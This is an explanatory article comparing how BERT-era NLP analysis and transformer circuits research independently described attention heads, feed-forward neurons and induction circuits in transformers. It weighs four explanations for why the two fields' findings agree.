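# Findings made twice about transformers, by BERT-era analysis and by transformer circuits research

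## Transformers, BERT, GPT and the two research communities

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of words into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), revises those vectors layer by layer, and then predicts a word from them. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Training sets a model's millions or billions of weights automatically, so its builders know its layout but do not know in advance what each part will do.

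Two groups of researchers have tried to find out how transformers work. BERT-era analysis is the work of academics in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. From about 2018, they studied what the parts of BERT and similar models represent and do. Transformer circuits research began at the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Its researchers try to reverse engineer transformers, mostly GPT-type models, into algorithms that a person can follow. The two groups worked largely separately and reported several similar findings. How much weight that agreement deserves depends partly on how similar their models and methods were.

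### One sentence through a transformer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for machine translation. A tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "The river froze in January." into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer name such as "Dursley" may become "D", "urs" and "ley". The model then looks up a stored vector, called an embedding, for each token and adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the sentence. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models, each of these vectors has 768 numbers.

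Each token now has a running vector of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream. The layers of the model add to this vector instead of replacing it. If h is the vector at one position when it enters a block of the model, then the vector that leaves the block is

h′ = h + a + f

where a is the output of the attention heads at that position and f is the output of the feed-forward layer. BERT-base repeats this block 12 times. The final vector is therefore the original embedding plus everything that every head and every feed-forward layer has added, which is why researchers can ask how much a single component contributed.

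Transformers also rescale their vectors at regular points, a step called layer normalisation, which complicates the sum slightly. In the 2017 design, which BERT follows closely, the rescaling is applied to the stream itself after each addition. In the models that Elhage and colleagues describe, it is applied to the copy that each layer takes as input, which leaves the stream unchanged.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for each token. To update "froze", the head takes the query of "froze" and computes its dot product with the key of every token the head may attend to. It divides these scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key, because large scores would otherwise leave training with almost no gradient to work with. The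 softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head's result is the average of the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The weights are the head's attention pattern. If the weight from "froze" to "river" is 0.9, most of what the head adds to the vector at "froze" comes from "river". BERT-base has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Textbooks describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so each head is a separate unit. They also analyzed two parts of a head separately. The queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, while the values and output matrix determine what it carries over and what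 effect that has.

The feed-forward layer comes next and handles each position by itself. In the notation of Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, and leaving out constant terms,

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one position, K and V are matrices of learned weights, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The same formula written out as a sum is easier to read:

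FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each row kᵢ of K produces a single number, which is large when x points in a similar direction. The layer multiplies the row vᵢ by this number and adds the result to the residual stream. Each pair of rows kᵢ and vᵢ is a neuron. The layer usually has four times as many neurons as x has numbers, or 3,072 per layer in BERT-base. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer's blocks.

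The words "key" and "value" mean different things in the two formulas. In attention, the model computes keys and values from the tokens of the current text, so "river" has a key only when it appears in that text. In a feed-forward layer, they are weights fixed by training and are the same for every text. The feed-forward formula also has no softmax, so its coefficients need not add up to one. The shared vocabulary comes from a resemblance between the formulas, which the designers of the transformer noted in 2017, according to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022). Researchers still use this resemblance. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, starts by reading feed-forward weights as keys and values.

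After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an output matrix, or unembedding, to get one score (logit) for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns these scores into probabilities. After processing "The river froze in", for example, a GPT-type model uses the vector at "in" to assign a probability to "January" and every other possible next token.

### How BERT and GPT differ

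The original transformer had an encoder that took in the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. BERT uses only an encoder and GPT only a decoder, which is why researchers speak of encoder models and decoder models.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) lets every token attend to every other token, including those that come later. Such a model can't learn by predicting the next word, because that word is already in its input, so BERT learns by recovering hidden words instead. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict the originals. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Given "The river [blank] in January", BERT can use both "river" and "January" to predict "froze".

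BERT also places special tokens in every input. [CLS] stands at the start, and [SEP] marks the end of a segment, for example between a question and a passage. In training, the model uses the final vector at the [CLS] position to predict whether the second segment followed the first in the source text.

In GPT, a token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model enforces this by setting the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. It is trained to predict the next token at every position. Every position can attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows. In BERT, every position can attend to [CLS] and [SEP], but their vectors depend on the rest of the sentence.

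The two kinds of training would plausibly produce different internals, because in GPT the vector that starts out as "froze" has to end up as a prediction of "in", while in BERT the vector at a hidden position has to end up as the hidden word itself. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* by training transformers on next-word prediction, on masked words and on translation, with the same architecture, data and starting weights. They estimated how much information each layer's vectors retained about the input token. This information declined from layer to layer in the next-word model, but in the masked-word model it declined and then came back in the top two layers. Such estimates are difficult to make from limited samples, so they also used a second statistical method to compare the models' vectors. The training task made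 a much larger difference than the random starting weights did, and the masked-word model was closer to the translation model than to the next-word model.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence from the attention weights. A head's raw score between tokens i and j is xᵢWxⱼᵀ, where W combines the query and key matrices. If W is symmetric, "froze" gives "river" the same raw score that "river" gives "froze". Whenever token j helps to predict token i, training adds a small multiple of the product xᵢᵀxⱼ to W. In two-way training, each token of a pair helps to predict the other, so the additions roughly mirror each other and W moves towards symmetry. In next-token training, tokens help to predict only later tokens, and a few columns of W grow much larger than the rest. The paper derives this mathematically, then reports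 the expected difference between published two-way models (BERT and ModernBERT) and next-token models (GPT, LLaMA3 and Mistral).

So a finding that appears in both kinds of model holds despite a change that demonstrably alters the weights. But BERT-base and the first GPT are the same size, have almost the same architecture apart from the restriction on attention, and learned from ordinary running text. Some of what they have in common may follow from these similarities.

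### Probing, ablation and circuits

Probing means training a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to test what information they contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a probe that tries to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, and a powerful probe may have memorised the answers from its own training data.

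Ablation is a more direct test of whether a model uses a component. The researcher removes or overwrites the component and observes how the output changes. For instance, one can set a head's output to zero and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next word.

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D". A previous-token head and an induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, together make "urs" the likely continuation. Researchers identify circuits by combining ablations with direct study of the weights.

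### The two communities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount the history of both groups. Their earlier papers belong to the academic side, which may affect their judgements.

By their account, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, at first mainly on recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. The field gained its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018 and a track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in 2020. By then BERT and other transformers had taken over most NLP tasks. Researchers typically asked whether a model represents grammar and, if so, in which layer and which heads or neurons.

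The other community came from computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of articles that he and colleagues at OpenAI published from March 2020 to April 2021. In them, they reverse engineered an image classifier neuron by neuron. Several of them moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Elhage and colleagues started with decoder models that had at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. They wanted to explain completely how such a model computes its output, hoping this would help explain and anticipate safety problems in large models. Many who joined them came from outside NLP, often because they worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers.

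Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that, within language modelling, the newer community's goals and methods continued those of the existing field, and that the real difference was cultural. Elhage and colleagues instead say that their goal was different, because they sought an end-to-end mechanism while earlier work had described attention patterns. The two communities also overlapped in the models they studied. Geva and colleagues, who belong to academic NLP, studied a 16-layer model that predicts the next word.

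The table lists the findings that appear in both literatures. Most of the academic dates come from Saphra and Wiegreffe's history. The 2020 dates in the last column belong to two forerunners of the Anthropic programme. One is the work on image models, and the other is the logit lens, a method for reading predictions from intermediate layers that a member of the online forum LessWrong proposed.

| Finding | BERT-era analysis | Transformer circuits research |
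|---|---|---|
| Some attention heads have recognisable jobs, such as attending to the previous token | 2019, with first remarks in 2017 | 2021 |
| An attention pattern can mislead about what a head contributes | 2019 | 2021 |
| Heads whose function does not apply place their attention where it changes little | 2019, on [SEP] | 2021, on the first token |
| Each feed-forward neuron pairs an input pattern with an output vector | 2020, with the formal resemblance noted in 2017 | 2021 |
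| Intermediate layers already hold a readable prediction | 2020 | 2020 |
| Early layers deal with local features and later layers with more abstract ones | 2019 in BERT, earlier in recurrent models | 2022 |
| Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, others to several unrelated things | 2017 for one, 2020 for several | 2020 in image models, 2021 in language models |

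## Four views of what the shared findings show

When two groups of researchers report the same thing about transformers, the simplest explanation is that trained networks really contain it. The groups may instead have used the same misleading method, or given one name to two different things. The finding may also be real but hold only because of how engineers designed the models. Each explanation has support in the literature, although much of it comes from authors who were not comparing BERT-era analysis with transformer circuits research.

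### The structure belongs to trained networks

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening article of OpenAI's series on image models, presents three claims about neural networks as speculative. The first two are that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's vectors that respond to some property of the input, and that weights connect these features into circuits. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

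Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. Some neurons respond to curved lines at a particular angle. Others respond to patches of the image with fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, which seems to help the model find the edges of objects against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both kinds in four different architectures. They had not expected the second kind, and it confused them at first, so they were not simply finding what they were looking for. They also noted that researchers already accept universality for the first layer of image models, which reliably learns simple edge filters. If later layers contain meaningful features too, it would be natural for those to recur.

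Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and offered another explanation for it. A neuron that detects fur and one that detects dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures, so neurons in two models can correlate strongly without detecting the same thing. A proper test would first establish what several features are, then show that the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, form in many models.

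The hypothesis is about models and tasks, not researchers. To explain why two communities agree, its supporters have to add that people who study the same parts will eventually describe them in the same way, whatever their training or methods. With that addition, the view explains the agreement directly. If the hypothesis were true, the findings would also be valuable, because researchers could build what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table" of features and use it for new models. If universality were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and study each from scratch.

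*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by distinguishing strong from weak universality. Under strong universality, detailed findings about mechanisms would transfer readily between models, while under weak universality they may depend on the model family and the task. The paper cites recurring attention patterns, features and circuits as support for weak universality. The findings shared by the two communities are mostly of this kind.

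*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that separately trained models learn the same features only up to a rotation. The reason lies in the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues noted, one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model does, provided that one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it. If x is a vector in the stream, W a matrix that reads from it and R a rotation, then

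(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

Two training runs have no reason to store a feature along the same direction, even if both learn it, so comparing their weights directly would make the models look different when they are not. Some apparent counterexamples to universality may also depend on how researchers compare the models. Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks learned unrelated circuits for the same modular arithmetic, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that universality may hold there.

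### The agreement comes from shared instruments

Both communities looked at attention maps and tried to work out what a neuron does by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. If these methods tend to produce orderly results regardless of what the model is doing, two groups that use them will agree and may both be wrong.

This had already happened elsewhere in interpretability, with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's decision. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) discuss the case in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had found that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps after they reset all of the model's weights. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. They looked sensible because people also find edges important.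 Different laboratories could have used these methods and confirmed one another's results even if the maps didn't reflect what the model had learned.

Leavitt and Morcos make a similar criticism of research on single neurons, including *Zoom In* and earlier studies of language models. In their example, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a program that searches for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square. Even an accurate picture of what activates a neuron would not show that the neuron is responsible for a specific part of the network's behaviour or is typical of the network.

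Two papers give evidence of the same problem in transformers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated random directions about as often as in those that most strongly activated real neurons. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can handle a simple bracket-matching language even when one layer's attention pattern is nearly random.

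*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the most general case. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and got apparently significant brain activity, because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper's own demonstration gives 300 sentences from film reviews to a BERT model with entirely random weights. The model's vectors correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe could predict this with some success. A standard correction would remove those correlations, but the paper focuses more on results that are clearly better than chance yet no better than a random network would give. It cites such problems for sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's vectors as sums of learned directions, and for methods that search for circuits. It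 proposes running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model as well.

These authors criticise methods, so extending their criticisms to the agreement between the two communities is an inference. The inference is reasonable where a shared finding rests on a single kind of picture. It is much weaker for the claim that each feed-forward neuron pairs an input pattern with an output vector, because that pairing follows from the layer's formula and doesn't depend on any method of analysis. Researchers can also use evidence other than pictures. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. For one argument, they set the weights by hand and obtained neurons that behaved much like the originals. Wen and colleagues say that their own results do not contradict work that seeks to understand a particular model at the circuit level.

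### The findings only look alike

Elhage and colleagues say that earlier work described attention patterns, while they looked for an end-to-end mechanism. If they are right, the same phrases may refer to different findings in the two literatures.

Induction heads are their best example. When a text that contains "Mr Dursley" reaches a second "Mr D", the induction head at that "D" attends to "urs". This works only because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied information about the first "D" into the vector at "urs". The induction head matches that information against its own "D". Elhage and colleagues point out that someone who had only the attention patterns would see one head attend to the previous token and another attend to "urs", and would misunderstand what the previous-token head is for. On this view, BERT-era analysis described the head's attention to the previous token,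 while circuits research made it part of an explanation of how induction heads work.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, explain that a descriptive model records regularities, whereas a mechanistic explanation identifies the parts and activities that together produce them. A mechanistic explanation is more useful to anyone who wants to change the system. However, Williams and colleagues do not think the distinction separates the two communities, and they also call earlier work in NLP and computer vision "mechanistic".

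Saphra and Wiegreffe see continuity between NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability, and reject the idea that their goals were different. In their history, Olah chose the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which dominated interpretability in computer vision. The approach was new in computer vision but not in NLP, where researchers had found both correlational and causal links between attention and syntax by 2019, and many studies of single neurons included interventions. Saphra and Wiegreffe also report that academics complained publicly about newcomers who "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing tools.

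They add that a strict end-to-end standard would exclude most of the early circuits research too. An induction head can only partly explain how a model continues "ABABA" with "B". A complete account would also have to cover how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting "B".

Saphra and Wiegreffe have the stronger argument about most of the published work. Elhage and colleagues came close to an end-to-end account only in the very small models they began with, and they acknowledge following earlier papers on attention heads. Their work was still more ambitious than most earlier work, and Saphra and Wiegreffe themselves credit the research on induction heads with moving from single heads to the interaction between pairs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes a middle position, treating mechanistic interpretability as the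 part of the wider study of model internals that concentrates on translating computations into algorithms.

The dispute over goals can't settle whether the findings match, because two researchers may want to know different things about the same head. Elhage and colleagues never claim that the resemblance is superficial, so this view goes further than their remark. Supporting it would require showing, for each finding, that the two communities described different behaviour.

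### The structure follows from the design

Another possibility is that the shared findings are accurate and result from the transformer's design. They would then hold for models built and trained in a certain way, and engineers could make them disappear by changing the design or the training.

The transformer's formulas suggest how this could work. Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head must attend to something even when its function does not apply. A token where the attention does little harm is a convenient place. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to the residual stream, may explain why researchers can read predictions from intermediate layers. Every layer writes into the same space that the output matrix reads. Elhage and colleagues note that the logit lens, which applies the output matrix early, depends on this additive structure. Without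 residual connections, each layer could represent information in its own way.

The training objective could explain some of the attention heads. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that previous-token heads and induction heads are closely tied to what language models learn to do, because keeping track of earlier tokens helps a model predict the next one. Much the same reasoning applies to BERT, since the neighbours of a hidden word help to predict it. Trott concludes that the field will progress by working out which design properties lead to which mechanisms.

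No single author sets out this view in full. Trott comes closest, and two papers from 2026 supply part of the motivation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that researchers have generally prioritized describing mechanisms over explaining how and why they form. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that neglecting the causes can be misleading. It gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class, which once looked like a promising way to interpret networks but turned out to be a side effect of training.

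This view and universality are hard to tell apart with the models the two communities studied. BERT and GPT both use softmax attention and residual connections, so a finding that appears in both fits either view equally well. Comparing them is more informative about the effects of the training objective and the restriction on attention, which differ between the two. To test the effects of softmax and residual connections, researchers need models that lack one or the other.

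### Where the views disagree

The views lead to different predictions about whether the two communities found the same phenomenon or only used the same name, whether the part they describe has a causal role, whether the finding also appears in other models, and how independent the two discoveries were. The answers may vary between findings, so one view could be right about attention heads and another about neurons.

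| Question | Structure of trained networks | Shared instruments | Only look alike | Design choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same phenomenon or only same name? | Same phenomenon, and both communities' methods pick out the same parts of a given model | Same picture, which may not correspond to anything in the model | Same name for different behaviour, or for a pattern in one case and a mechanism in the other | Same phenomenon wherever the relevant design is the same |
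| Causal role? | Yes, and ablation changes the output as expected | Often little or none | Must be shown separately for each community's finding | Yes, within that design |
| Recurrence? | Across training runs, sizes and architectures | Wherever researchers use the instrument, even on random networks | The name recurs, but the mechanism may not | Across training runs and sizes, until someone changes the responsible design choice |
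| Independence? | Researchers with quite different methods would still agree | Agreement depends on common methods and fades without them | There is little real agreement to explain | Researchers may be independent, but their models share a design |

Whether two findings are the same depends on what counts as "same". Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. They can perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, interact with other parts in the same way, or occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations. A head's number within its layer is not on the list, because that number is arbitrary. Trott considers function the only strict requirement. An attention pattern alone does not establish function, so two heads that both attend to the previous token may perform different functions.

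Ablation is the usual test of causal role, but it can mislead in both directions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that large networks often contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. If a researcher removes one and another compensates, a part that normally matters will seem unimportant. Researchers can also find several incompatible circuits that each appear to explain the same behaviour. So a successful intervention is good evidence that a finding is more than a description, but it does not prove that the proposed explanation is right.

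Evidence about recurrence is often missing. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* notes that when researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, they typically do not know whether it also exists in the next larger model or in a second training run of the same model. The available models are also a poor sample of the possible ones because, as Trott observes, people mostly built them for particular research or commercial purposes. Two groups of researchers can work without any contact and still study models that share most of their design, which makes their findings less independent.

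## Whether both communities found the same kinds of attention heads

Both communities reported attention heads with recognisable functions, but the functions they found only partly overlap. BERT-era researchers found heads that attend to a neighbouring word, to a grammatically related word or to the rarest word in a sentence. Transformer circuits researchers found heads that attend to the previous token and induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. Differences between the models explain some of the difference in findings. The choice of test also matters, because researchers can't find induction heads by testing for grammar, or heads that follow grammar by testing on random tokens.

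### Testing heads for grammar

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 heads as a grammar classifier that needs no training. They used newspaper sentences labelled with dependency relations, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The cat chased a mouse", for example, "mouse" is the direct object of "chased", and "the" is the determiner of "cat". For every word, they took the other word that received the most attention from the head, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP], and counted how often it was the correct grammatical partner.

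A head can do well on this test without tracking grammar. Determiners often come just before their nouns, so a head that always attends to the next word would often find the right noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a baseline that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation. For direct objects, the baseline picks the word two places to the left and is right 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the best head.

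Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT-large and RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained for longer on more data. Each model has 384 heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested the 48 heads in a translation model's encoder, using an automatic parser to identify the grammatical relations. The table shows the accuracy of the best head for each relation, in per cent, with the fixed-distance baseline in brackets. The translation figures are for an English-to-Russian model trained on film and television subtitles.

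| Relation | BERT-base | BERT-large | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object and verb | 86.8 (40.0) | 86.4 (40.5) | 84 (46) |
| Determiner and noun | 94.3 (51.7) | 96.3 (56.7) | not tested |
| Subject and verb | 58.5 (45.5) | 60.7 (40.4) | 77 (45) |
| Adjective and noun | 75.6 (68.3) | 84.0 (78.7) | 81 (80) |
| Adverb and the word it modifies | 48.8 (40.2) | 62.6 (57.6) | 42 (33) |

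The columns are only roughly comparable because the sentences and scoring rules differ. Htut and colleagues, for example, counted a link in either direction as correct. Still, all three models have a head that finds direct objects about twice as often as the baseline does. The evidence for adjectives is weak because a head that attended to a fixed position would do almost as well. For compound nouns, the best head in BERT-base beat the baseline by only 0.2 percentage points.

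Htut and colleagues also ran the test on a copy of BERT-large with random weights. Its best head found 12.9% of direct objects and 12.6% of determiners. Critics of interpretability methods have asked for this kind of control, and the result counts against the idea that the method produces syntactic heads by itself. The scoring leaves some room for judgement. One head in BERT-base links possessives to the "'s", and Clark and colleagues counted this as correct although the standard annotation marks a different word. They took the mismatch as a sign that BERT had learned its own version of the relation rather than copying a human scheme.

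No single head handles grammar as a whole. The best head in BERT-base found the right partner for 34.5% of words across all relations, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always picks the next word. Htut and colleagues also looked for a general parsing head. They treated a head's attention weights as the strengths of possible links between words, and computed the tree that joins all the words with the greatest total strength. These trees were only slightly better than one that links each word to its neighbour, even though the researchers had given the method the correct root of each sentence. Training BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical made little difference.

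Clark and colleagues got a much better result by training a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads, together with standard word vectors. It found the right partner for 77% of words. So BERT's attention contains a good deal of grammatical information, spread over many heads that each cover a few relations. One head also does well on a task beyond grammar. When a text mentions the same person or thing twice, this head picks out the earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a simple rule-based system.

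### Which heads a translation model can lose

Voita and colleagues began with the heads that mattered most to the translation, instead of starting with a list of grammatical relations. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that takes the score of the model's top prediction and divides it backwards among the components that produced it. In each layer, a few heads received far more of the score than the rest. The researchers examined the attention patterns of these heads and found three jobs:

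- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position, in practice the previous or next token, at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head beats the fixed-distance baseline for some grammatical relation by at least 10%.
- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. Every model had one in its first layer. In the model trained on subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word.

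The subject relation shows how much the training text can matter. The best head at attending from a verb to its subject was right 77% of the time in the subtitle model, but only 45% in a model trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset, where the baseline was 35%. About half of the subjects in the subtitles were in the first or second person ("I", "you"), compared with 9% in WMT. Voita and colleagues suggested that this variety makes the subject more important for choosing the right verb form, but they did not test the explanation.

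They then removed heads to find out which ones the model needed. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate gᵢ, which can range from zero (head removed) to one (head kept). They would have liked to penalise the model for every open gate, but a simple count does not change smoothly, so ordinary training can't minimise it. They made the gates random during training and penalised the expected number of open ones:

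L = L_translation + λ Σᵢ (1 − P(gᵢ = 0))

A larger λ removes more heads. Almost every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. The researchers kept the decoder's weights fixed so it could not take over functions from the encoder.

Cutting the WMT model from 48 encoder heads to 10 lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points. Cutting the subtitle model to four heads lowered its score by 0.25 points. Heads with recognisable jobs tended to be the last to be removed, and a subtitle model with 17 heads still had heads doing all the jobs the researchers had identified.

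This is stronger evidence than attention patterns alone, but it does not show that each surviving head did the same job in the full model. The encoder kept learning as it lost heads, and some jobs moved to different heads. For example, positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment does show that these jobs are worth keeping when a translation model has only a few heads.

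### How an induction head finds its target

Elhage and colleagues worked out what heads do from their weights. In a model with one attention layer, each head can be written as two large tables. The QK table combines the query and key matrices with the token embeddings, and shows how strongly each token in the vocabulary would attend to every other. The OV table combines the value and output matrices with the embeddings and the unembedding, and shows how attending to a given token would change the score of every possible next token.

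With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues also needed a summary. They used eigenvalues, which measure how much a matrix stretches certain directions. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the scores of those same tokens, so mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a head copies. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads, though they caution that the measure is not proof.

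A copying head in a one-layer model has no way to look for the token that followed an earlier "A", since the vector at that position says nothing about "A". An induction head solves this by relying on a previous-token head, as in the "Mr Dursley" example. Suppose the text is "A B … A" and the model has to predict what comes next. Let a and b be the embeddings of the two tokens, written as rows. Leaving out positions, layer normalisation and other heads, the circuit works as follows:

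1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "B" attends to "A". It adds aP to the residual stream there, where P is the product of the head's value and output matrices. The vector at "B" is now b + aP.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the second "A" compares its query with the key at "B". If W is the product of the induction head's query and key matrices, the raw score is aW(b + aP)ᵀ, which equals aWbᵀ + aWPᵀaᵀ.
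3. The last term compares the current token with the token that came before "B". The weights make this term large when the two are the same, whichever token "A" happens to be. The induction head therefore attends to "B".
4. The induction head copies what it finds, which raises the score of "B" as the next token.

The head does not attend to the first "A" in this way, because the vector there contains information about whatever came before it. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because the earlier head changes the keys that the later head uses.

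"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" checked its explanation of induction heads in two ways. First, it gave the model a random sequence of tokens three times in a row. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help on such a sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens. Second, it looked at the eigenvalues of the matrices that do the matching and the copying, and these were strongly positive for every induction head. This second check isn't circular, even though the paper had picked out these heads for their strong connection to the previous-token head, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

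They later corrected a programming error that had hidden some connections between heads. Two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The link to the previous-token head remained, so the four steps still describe the simplest version of the circuit, though it can be more complicated in practice.

Reading weights this way is much harder in large models with feed-forward layers, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. Some later work uses only the attention condition. For example, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if it gives the right token more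 than 0.3 of its attention on average.

The two communities' methods are more similar than the emphasis on reverse engineering suggests. Testing attention on repeated random tokens is quite similar to the test that Clark and colleagues used, because both measure how well a head's attention matches a target that the researcher chose in advance. The random text makes it easier to rule out other reasons for attending to the target, but neither score shows how the head finds it.

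### Positional heads

Positional heads are the clearest match between the two literatures. In BERT-base, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that put more than half on the next token. Elhage and colleagues found a few mainly positional heads in their one-layer models and a previous-token head in their induction circuit. Next-token heads can't exist in a decoder model because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

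More recent work has found previous-token heads feeding later heads in much larger decoders. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models a series of wrong sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=", where continuing the pattern gives 7. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, certain heads at each wrong answer attend to the "=" just before it and record that the answer was unexpected. At the final "=", later heads attend to those answers and add one to the result. Replacing the output of six of these later heads made the model go back to ordinary addition. Ye and colleagues found the same two groups of heads in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B.

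Clark and colleagues did not trace which later heads in BERT use the output of its positional heads, so their work does not show whether the positional heads serve a similar purpose.

The rare-word head that Voita and colleagues found has no obvious counterpart in circuits research. Their models had to translate every uncommon word in the sentence, so such a head may be more useful there than in a model that only predicts the next token.

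### Syntactic heads in decoder models

The evidence for heads that follow grammar still comes mainly from encoders. A 2025 review, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, says that research has amply demonstrated such heads, but four of the five papers it cites for this date from 2018 or 2019.

The restriction on attention also makes some of the BERT results impossible to repeat in decoders. In "the cat", BERT's determiner head attends from "the" to "cat". In a decoder, "the" can't attend to "cat", so only a head that attends from "cat" to "the" could link the two. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts the BERT-era scoring to decoders and notes that each pair of words has one possible attention link instead of two. But a direct object usually follows its verb in English, so a decoder could in principle have a head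 that attends from objects to verbs, as one in BERT does.

Decoders do have some syntactic heads. Ryu and Lewis reported in 2021 that four heads in GPT-2 consistently attend from verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) found that disrupting these heads had a clearer effect than disrupting random heads, but only on one of two measures. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes "local syntactic heads" in circuits for reasoning tasks. In "Donna has apple", such a head attends from "apple" to "Donna". Elhage and colleagues mention heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

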